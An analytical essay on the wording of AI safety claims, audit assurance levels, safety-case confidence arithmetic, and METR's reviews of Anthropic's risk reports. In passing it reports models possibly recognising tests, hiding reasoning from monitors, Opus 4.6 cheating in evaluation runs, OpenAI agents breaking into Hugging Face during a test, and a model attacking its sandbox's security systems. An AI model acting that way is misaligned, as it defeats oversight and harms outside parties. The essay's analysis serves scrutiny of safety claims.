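If readers will apply a claim to deployment, a writer can honestly qualify it with "in our evaluations" as long as they also explain how the evaluations differ from use and what is known about whether the model recognises tests. AISI did this for Opus 5. It reported that the model had not compromised safety research in AISI's unprompted tests, but wrote that it "cannot be confident" that good performance there represents behaviour in deployment, because the model might have recognised the test and acted on that recognition.

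An evaluator can also withhold the verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Withholding a verdict gives readers less information than a restricted claim would, but nobody can quote it as a pass.

Readers will probably miss a restriction that is far from the claim it limits. Anthropic's "most aligned" sentence is on page 3 of the system card, while AISI's warning is on page 105. The wording can also loosen within a document. On page 102, Anthropic calls Opus 5 "one of our most aligned models ever", although the rest of that sentence mentions the metrics it tested.

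The phrase "in our evaluations" is also easy to cut when quoting a sentence such as "The assistant does not produce harmful output in our evaluations". "The assistant produced no harmful output in reply to 520 test prompts" is harder to misquote, because the past tense and the number tie it to the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own edits, since a restricted claim helps only readers who notice that it is weaker.

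## What assured says about who checked and how

Giving assurance about a safety claim means reporting how well someone has checked it. If an auditor spends six months on the invented assistant instead of two weeks, the assistant is no safer, but readers have more reason to trust the auditor's conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

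In accounting, assurance comes from an independent outsider. In engineering, the developer writes an "assurance case", such as a safety case, and an assessor reviews the argument. In everyday speech, a builder who assures a client that the roof will hold may have checked nothing. A developer who calls version 2.1 "assured" could mean any of these.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The accountants' definitions are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for checks on anything other than past financial results. Its central idea is engagement risk, the risk that an auditor gives a clean conclusion about information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work. The auditor may, for example,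 examine fewer items and rely more on asking the company's staff than on testing its controls.

Auditors word the two conclusions differently. Suppose the invented developer publishes its result of no harmful replies to 520 prompts and hires an auditor to check the report. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states a conclusion in positive form:

> In our opinion, the developer has reported the results of this evaluation correctly, in all material respects, under its published grading rules.

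With limited assurance, the auditor states only what the work did not turn up:

> Based on the work we did, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer has reported these results incorrectly.

The second sentence has the same weakness as "no evidence of harmful output", because an auditor who hardly looked could truthfully write it. IAASB therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. The work must also be enough to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance can still range from just above this minimum to just below reasonable assurance. The standard gives no percentages because the level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", so readers cannot translate "reasonable assurance"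 into a figure such as 95%.

Both conclusions are about the developer's report. Even reasonable assurance that the developer counted and graded correctly would leave open whether the prompts resembled what users ask, and so whether the assistant is safe in use.

An auditor can also give different grades to different parts of a report. One of the model reports in IAASB (2025) for companies' sustainability disclosures combines reasonable and limited assurance. An AI auditor might likewise give reasonable assurance about the count of harmful replies and limited assurance about the developer's statement that the filters were on throughout. A headline that the report "received reasonable assurance" would then be true only of the count.

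### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for the companies that build the most capable AI. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in what auditors can see, how long they have, and how much they must rely on the company's word. The table shortens the paper's descriptions and gives its January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

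| Level | Duration | Access | Model conclusion | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internal workings, safety documents, records of decisions, interviews with staff | We repeated the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
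| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, any process or decision, continuing access to safety communications | We can see all major training runs, and records of computing use show no hidden run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company, inspections of its buildings at short notice | Checks on hardware and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

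At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, as well as glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They can miss capabilities that only skilled elicitation reveals, and they can't detect deliberate concealment. If the invented developer had tried ten sets of prompts and published only one that gave a clean result, these auditors would probably never know. AAL-2 auditors have a better chance of finding out, because they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and look for cherry-picked results. But they still assume that their sample is typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a system that it never disclosed.

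AAL-3 auditors should discover most concealment, including secret training runs large enough to matter, but they could still be fooled if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditors must expect the company to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it with the verification of arms control treaties. Their executive summary says that auditors at this level "can rule out the possibility of materially significant deception". They are more careful in their detailed description, where they concede that auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

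None of the four model conclusions is that a system is safe. From AAL-2 upwards, they are mostly about what the company did. Brundage and colleagues' reason is that an audit can be right about one product and still mislead readers about the company. The invented developer might sell version 2.1 with well-tested filters while its own staff use a more capable version that has none. A small change, such as a looser filter or a new tool, can also make an audit of the product itself outdated within days or weeks. ISAE 3000 does not require auditors to make further checks after the date of their report. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true.

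By January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators had carried out early pilots at AAL-1, the lowest level and the peak of practice at the time. Standards in some other fields wouldn't count such short engagements as audits. The estimated date for AAL-2 has since passed, but it was a forecast of what would be possible if companies invested in methods and in protecting their secrets, so it isn't evidence that anyone has completed such an audit. A reader can estimate the level of later outside work, such as AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 or the reviews by the evaluation organisation METR, by asking what the reviewers could see and what they had to take on trust.

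Cost may keep many audits at the lower levels. With what they call very high uncertainty, Brundage and colleagues put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and the top two levels at several million dollars a year. They would require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3, but at AAL-1 they ask for little more than disclosure of conflicts of interest. (Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some interest in there being more audits.)

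### Claims, evidence and doubts in a safety case

From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would check the developer's safety case. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop it, use an aviation example in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) to explain why a safety case needs more than test results. A catastrophic failure of an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which would take a single aircraft about 115,000 years to fly. If engineers know nothing else about a system, a failure-free test gives them only about a 50% chance that it will run for the same length of time again without a failure. If they were already 95% confident before the test that the system had no critical faults, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as the test. They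 need a safety case to justify that earlier confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby separate a safety case's claims about what someone measured from the more useful claims that the developer wants to draw from them. They illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. American planes were returning from combat with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed more armour, even though the fuselage had more holes, because the figures came only from planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not returned.

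The developer of version 2.1 needs a "side-claim" to get from the 520 clean replies to a claim about deployment. A side-claim is a condition under which that step is sound. Here it would be that the prompts resemble users' requests, and the developer needs separate evidence for it.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if correct, would invalidate a step in the argument. One might be that the graders overlook subtle harm. Until someone resolves this doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, including the claim that the system is safe. The developer could try to refute the doubt by having specialists regrade a sample of the replies. If the specialists find harm that the graders missed, the developer has to change the system or the argument.

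The developer can also accept a minor defeater as a residual doubt, after showing that it poses very little risk. But small doubts can add up. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the example of unresolved warnings from a program that checks software, where ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. The aim is to challenge the argument so thoroughly that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

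AI developers may find it hard to show that a residual doubt is small. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers cyberattacks of a kind nobody has seen before. A developer can't test for them in advance, so one proposal is to watch for them after release and take the system offline if they appear. But the developer may doubt that the monitoring would detect something so unfamiliar. To accept that doubt, the developer must estimate how likely and severe the attacks are, which is hard because they are unknown.

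Bloomfield and Rushby, who write mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, think justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so an AI developer can organise a safety case with the vocabulary of Assurance 2.0 and still fall far short of its standard.

### Why seven steps need 99.3% each

Decision-makers may want a number for their confidence in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to calculate one for a small part of the monitoring argument just described, the claim that the developer will detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within another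 day. Each smaller claim has a piece of evidence and a side-claim, and one further side-claim covers how the three fit together. The argument needs all seven of these components.

If the seven are independent and each holds with probability p, they all hold with probability p⁷. For 95% confidence overall:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.993

Each component therefore needs confidence of about 99.3%. A more cautious method, which doesn't assume independence, adds up the doubts instead. Dividing a total doubt of 5% equally among seven components allows about 0.7% each, so each component again needs confidence of about 99.3%.

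Seven components at 95% each would give 70% overall. The paper's illustrative figures, which range from 60% to 90%, give about 17%. These seven components are only a fragment of a safety case. If a full case had 50 such components, each would need about 99.9% for the overall figure to reach 95%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* acknowledges that the result depends on the structure of the argument. Confidence falls with every component here because the argument fails if any one of them does. A developer might instead find separate grounds for the same claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers are 95% confident in a claim about some software because of testing, and 90% confident in it because of an automatic analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both fail is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%. But this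 assumes that the methods are independent and sufficient. If the engineers are only 90% confident of that, the total falls to just under 90%, which is less than the 95% they had from testing alone.

The same inputs can therefore give very different levels of overall confidence. For three supporting claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 55% by adding the doubts and subtracting the sum from 100%, 61% by multiplying the confidences, and 99.7% if each claim is an independent ground for the conclusion. Readers can learn very little from a developer's figure without an explanation of how the claims fit together.

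Bloomfield and Rushby had already warned that the absolute values of such probabilities "carry little significance". They recommended using the probabilities to compare arguments or to find the weak parts of one. Under both the multiplying and the adding method, every component adds some doubt, so a developer can raise the total by deleting part of the argument, and a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. In 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use.

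They kept multiplication for some arguments, including the one about taking a system offline. The developer can revise the safety case only after detecting the attack, and removes the system only after doing both. Multiplying is correct here provided that each figure is the confidence in a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Every step therefore still needs very high confidence, even though the steps are not independent.

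Leaving out the numbers is also risky. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Their opposite example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns they hadn't put into numbers.

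### Confidence in the argument and the probability of harm

A percentage attached to a safety case is easy to misread. Here is a sentence that confuses two probabilities:

> We are 95% confident that the system is safe, so there is a 5% chance that it will cause a disaster.

The 95% is confidence that a claim is true. If the claim is that the risk of disaster is acceptably low, the remaining 5% is the chance that the risk is unacceptably high. A system can pose an unacceptable risk and never cause a disaster, just as most people who drive without a seat belt get home unhurt.

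*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares confidence in a claim to confidence in a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts sunshine, and past records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. That 95% describes the forecasting, and the forecast itself could also contain a probability, such as a 10% chance of rain. Similarly, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example claim "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines". Three nines means 99.9%, so the 95% is confidence that failures are fewer than 1 in 1,000.

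The two probabilities do combine. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a disaster in a year of deployment is at most 1 in 10,000, and is 95% confident in the claim. Suppose also that if the claim is wrong, the chance is 1 in 10. The overall chance is then at most

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0051

or about 1 in 200. This is far less than 5%, but it is also about 50 times the limit in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer claimed a limit of 1 in a million with the same confidence, the overall chance would still be about 1 in 200. Better checking that raised the confidence from 95% to 99% would reduce it to about 1 in 900.

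When a decision depends on a failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby advise putting the rate in the claim, where the developer has to justify it with evidence. An example is "harmful replies to fewer than 6 in 1,000 requests of the kind tested."

### Whether stated levels correct the impression

Critics can object that the word "assured" puts people's minds at rest however little the auditor has done. A company's press release may leave out "limited" when it reports "limited assurance". The accountants' higher grade, "reasonable assurance", may reassure people too little, because it can sound middling to someone who doesn't know it is the top grade.

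Defenders of the word "assured" can reply that stating a level corrects the impression. Brundage and colleagues designed their scale partly to tell readers what an audit could have missed, and a phrase like "AAL-1, three weeks, interface access only" does little to reassure. Buyers can also ask for a specific level. For example, a hospital could refuse any AI assistant whose developer had not passed an audit at AAL-2.

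This works for readers who know the scale, but others may not know which end is high. *Assurance 2.0* mentions two scales that engineers already use, one running from 1 (low) to 4 (high) and the other from E (low) to A (high). Brundage and colleagues learned late in their work that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and that "AAL" also stands for a grade of login security. Their term "limited assurance" is also the name of an accounting grade with its own definition.

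The IAASB requires auditors to state that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, evidently because it didn't expect the names alone to make this clear. Even when a law prescribes the wording of a report, an auditor may cite ISAE 3000 only if the report includes that statement and the other required elements. The rule helps people who read the report, but not those who see only the word "assured" in an advertisement. Experiments on audit wording are needed to show how many readers of the report understand the difference.

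A stated level is therefore a real improvement for a regulator or a professional buyer and a small one for the public. For a general reader, the developer of version 2.1 would do better to describe the check itself:

> An outside organisation tested version 2.1 for three weeks through the programming interface and found no harmful output with the filters on. We paid for the work and chose which internal documents the organisation saw.

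Someone who has never heard of AAL-1 can tell from this who did the checking and how much they had to take on trust.

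## What developers' reports claim and what reviewers found

Developers rarely use "verified", "validated" or "assured" in the main conclusions of recent system cards. They write that a model does not cross a threshold, that they cannot rule out a capability, or that a risk is "very low". To judge such a phrase, a reader needs to know what evidence led the developer to choose it and what evidence would have led to a different phrase.

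### From missing capabilities to sufficient safeguards

In the first half of 2025, developers mostly argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. On weapons of mass destruction, Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company published results from six multiple-choice tests, without a comparison to human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It placed o3 below that threshold, although o3 equalled or clearly beat experts on three of four biology tests.

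Critics objected in June 2025 that the companies didn't explain why such results indicated safety, or what results would have changed their minds. If a model can match experts on three tests and still be below the threshold, outsiders can't tell what score would put it above. Developers can reasonably reply that short, self-contained tests overstate how useful a model would be in a laboratory project lasting weeks. But a developer who argues this concedes that the tests don't settle whether the model is below the threshold, and has to produce other evidence that does.

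The scores also depended heavily on elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks. The evaluation organisation METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on those tasks, though Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable.

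Later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most capable models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that safeguards made the models safe enough to release. The companies had moved from an inability argument to a control argument, which needs different evidence. Readers now had to ask whether the filters caught harmful requests, whether the filters were always on, and whether a thief could copy the weights and run the model without them.

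The companies gave very different amounts of detail. OpenAI and Anthropic described their filters and published some evidence of how well they resisted attack. xAI wrote that its "models refuse almost all harmful requests" even without filters, but critics reported that its model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic called itself "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but its security standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. A hacker who takes over such an insider's account may gain the same access, so this exception could cover many outsiders too.

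Once a company relies on safeguards, it has less reason to work out exactly what a model can do. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that when the required safeguards are already in place, determining whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential", so it may discuss that question in less detail. This is a sensible way to allocate testing effort, but the safety claim then depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

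### Recent conclusions side by side

On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached that level. The table lists these statements alongside Anthropic's July 2026 conclusions about Opus 5 and two older conclusions from Google DeepMind and xAI.

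| Model | Capability or risk | Conclusion | Evidence offered | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Help with weapons of mass destruction | "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress" | Six multiple-choice tests, and red-teaming without published results | Not reached |
| xAI's models (2025) | Help with biological and chemical weapons | "models refuse almost all harmful requests" | Reported compliance of 0%, or 1% with a jailbreak | Safeguards sufficient |
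| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | CB-1, help with known weapons | "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" | More capable than earlier models that Anthropic treated the same way | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 5 | CB-2, help with new weapons | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on a long protein-design task | Not reached |
| Claude Opus 5 | Automated AI research | "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold" | No sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress due to AI, and not close to replacing its researchers | Not reached |
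| Claude Opus 5 | Harm from misaligned behaviour | "We therefore assess overall alignment risk as very low" | No new worrying traits compared with Claude Fable 5 | Graded |
| GPT-6 Astra (7 August 2026) | Critical cyber capability | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Cannot rule out |
| GPT-6 Astra (1 September 2026) | Critical cyber capability | "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | Reached |
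| GPT-6 Astra (1 September 2026) | Severe harm after release | "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Refusal training, filters, monitoring and limited access | Safeguards sufficient |

The claim that Astra reached Critical has some of the strongest evidence in the table, because a single success can prove that a system has an ability. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It then attacked the operating system in a similar way, going from an ordinary user's privileges to full control. OpenAI still had to use some judgment, since one version of its threshold requires such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" and another requires new attack strategies carried out from start to finish.

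Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", so "Critical" does not mean "too dangerous to release". The release depends on the last row of the table. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past the model's own training. Other safeguards should stop some of those, but to judge whether "sufficiently" is justified, a reader would need to know how often attacks get past all the safeguards combined and what rate OpenAI would consider too high.

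#### A conclusion that depends on a model's failure

The CB-2 conclusion for Opus 5 is harder to assess. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker model, partly because of an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project by itself. The goal was 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one.

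Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Anthropic ran an early snapshot of Opus 5 twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and the other produced no designs and gave no output for its last eight hours. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 tends to get stuck checking its own work.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, was not persuaded, because no sensible user would let a model idle for eight hours, and what matters is how much a skilled user can get out of it. Barnett and Thiergart raised the same problem about inferring a limit from a failure. There were only three runs here, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not run these experiments at scale. The conclusion may be right even if the comparison is weak, because if Mythos 5 is itself below the CB-2 threshold, Opus 5 could equal it and still be below the threshold.

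#### Conclusions inherited from earlier models

Anthropic also graded Opus 5's alignment risk "very low" by comparison, because Fable 5 had received that grade and Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits. Anthropic refers readers to an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for the reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a similar case, in which Anthropic produced no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview.

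Reusing an earlier assessment avoids wasted work if little has changed, but any mistake in it carries over to later models' assessments, and a reader of the newest system card may not realise how old the main argument is. The essay also gives reasons to doubt some of the evidence that was new for Opus 4.8. The behavioural measures may not capture what their names suggest, the model may have recognised the tests, and the judges were very similar models. It concludes that some of the card's reassurances go further than its evidence supports, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

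### Whether "very low" has a number

The phrase goes back to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They gave no probability. They said they had called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they weren't claiming that the risk was below a limit set in advance.

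Developers and reviewers have not distinguished consistently between "very low" and "low" risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the same risk "low" in its summary and "very low" further on, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the two terms mean much the same. But in August 2026, Anthropic presented a change from "very low" to "low" as a real increase in its estimate of misalignment risk.

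Risk can also rise without a change of grade. Anthropic assigned Claude Sonnet 5 "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". According to thezvi, Anthropic also described the risk from Opus 5 as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. These comparisons with earlier models are helpful, but people are likely to drop them when they repeat the grade. Suppose "very low" covered everything below 1 in 1,000. A risk could then grow 500 times, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000, and still be graded "very low".

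METR came closest to offering a number when it commented on a staff survey about whether a model could replace a junior researcher. It recommended adding an answer nearer to "very low", such as "<1% chance". That figure was for a capability, and few people would call a 1% chance of catastrophe very low, so the same words may need a different number for each kind of event.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out a formal model of misalignment risk but treats automated research and weapons less formally. Such a model can show readers which factors the risk depends on. To turn "low" into a probability, readers would also need a value for each factor, and the values for rare catastrophes would be little better than guesses. A developer who doesn't trust such guesses could still define grades such as "low" as broad ranges and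 say which evidence would move an AI model from one grade to the next.

### METR's three reviews

Anthropic gave METR access to its risk reports and private material, and let METR publish its own views. METR reviewed three arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk every time, but viewed the supporting evidence less favorably over time.

#### October 2025: agreement

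METR began its first review in August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft of the pilot report on Opus 4. METR disagreed mainly with the report's argument about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that humans and automated monitors would probably notice a dangerous motive, because Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a motive or recognising a test might not be a complex task, and that a model could learn to do either without writing anything down. METR still considered serious misalignment unlikely, because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

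As part of the review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including some about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been, which nobody outside the company could have learned from the first draft. Anthropic then revised several sections of the report.

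An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but had managed only one interview by publication. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into the model, and had to take many other answers on trust.

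#### March 2026: agreement with reservations

The second review was about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed but raised two major objections.

METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in Opus 4.6. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. These ratings are consistent, because the assessment could have found no evidence even if the model had such goals and hid them.

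METR had doubts because the model might have recognised that Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, and because outsiders had seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. When METR measured the models' abilities, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five, but it had not checked both models in the same way.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of them believed better software and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The system card added that three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR thought the version without these details somewhat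 overstated the result, and that employees might have felt pressure to change their minds.

METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement was therefore based partly on that record rather than on Anthropic's argument.

Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version too. The updated review dropped two significant and six minor issues but kept the same conclusion and both major objections. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the first version, which shows what Anthropic had written before receiving any criticism.

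#### May 2026: agreement despite inadequate evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reused the survey of 16 staff as the main evidence for a different conclusion. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The worry is that an AI system able to replace large research teams could speed up weapons development, or AI development itself, and upset the international balance of power.

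METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote of Anthropic's argument, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR would probably have disagreed about the risk if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, but it also had its own test results, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. A headline that reported only METR's agreement about the risk, or only its criticism of the evidence, would be accurate but misleading on its own.

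METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest probability staff could choose for the most important question was "<50%". If all 16 staff had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have received the same answers as if they had all thought it was 0.1%.

The survey also encouraged low answers. In it, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and one table listed capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but the procedure could move the total only toward lower risk.

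One of those five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic thought this person had been answering a different question and counted the answer as a no. In METR's more accurate wording, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR's original review called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated review reports no such problems, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. People who quote different versions of the review could therefore give opposite accounts of METR's opinion.

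METR also thought that Anthropic should have tried to rule out more than the full automation of AI research. Even if people still chose the direction of research, AI systems that wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up progress enormously. METR asked for an argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, since Anthropic was using that automation as an early warning for all of them.

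METR's review applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had published a separate risk assessment of the more capable Mythos Preview, so METR's agreement did not cover the company's strongest model.

#### How independent the reviews were

METR had more access than most outside testers. Its work had some features of the second level on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but METR mostly checked an argument rather than repeating Anthropic's evaluations.

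Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the reviews. It also had a general right to veto publication of the two 2026 reviews, but did not use it. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and nobody removed anything from the May review. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants Anthropic to give up the veto for future reviews and keep only the right to remove sensitive information.

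A reviewer who responds to a company's report also has to start from the risks and arguments that the company chose. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR instead wrote its own assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March 2026 and assesses the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally, in particular the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside the company's control. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies withheld further information that was important to the report's conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't judge for themselves whether information they can't see would have mattered.

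Outside review has not become routine. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in its August 2026 report. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so.

### Assurances and later events

An incident can contradict an earlier assurance only if both concern the same system, conditions and harm. Several events in 2026 nearly met this test.

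In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI wrote that it believed "our production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". Production safeguards are those on the version customers use, so the statement implies that the agents were running without them.

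If OpenAI is right, the incident doesn't refute a claim that the version customers used was safe. But a different version harmed Hugging Face, and a claim limited to public use doesn't cover what a model may do to outsiders during the developer's own tests. OpenAI now says that its safeguards must also cover unauthorised actions by a model during development.

OpenAI also built a test based on the incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the usual cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that these figures don't describe normal use. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, 100 tests without an attempt would leave a rate of up to about 3% plausible, and 1,000 would leave about 0.3%.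 Both limits assume that Astra did not recognise the opportunity as a test.

#### Two changes in Anthropic's August report

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic graded the alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low". Three weeks later, it raised its broader estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Both grades concern the danger of a misaligned system with access to sensitive resources, but they don't strictly conflict, since the first is for a single model and the second covers Anthropic's models together. thezvi says the August report covers events up to 15 July, before the Opus 5 system card came out. This suggests that Anthropic's assessment of the danger changed more than the danger itself did.

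In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers for detecting dangerous requests had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons upward, though not above "low".

This is a direct example of a weakness in control arguments. Developers usually test how well a filter works when it is on, and such a test can't reveal that some traffic never reaches the filter. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests but 5% of all requests bypass it. The share that gets through is

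0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6%, rather than the 1% that the filter's own test would suggest. (These numbers are invented, and the real gap may have been much smaller or larger.) In this example, the developer would gain far more by closing the gap than by perfecting the filter.

#### Claims that change after publication

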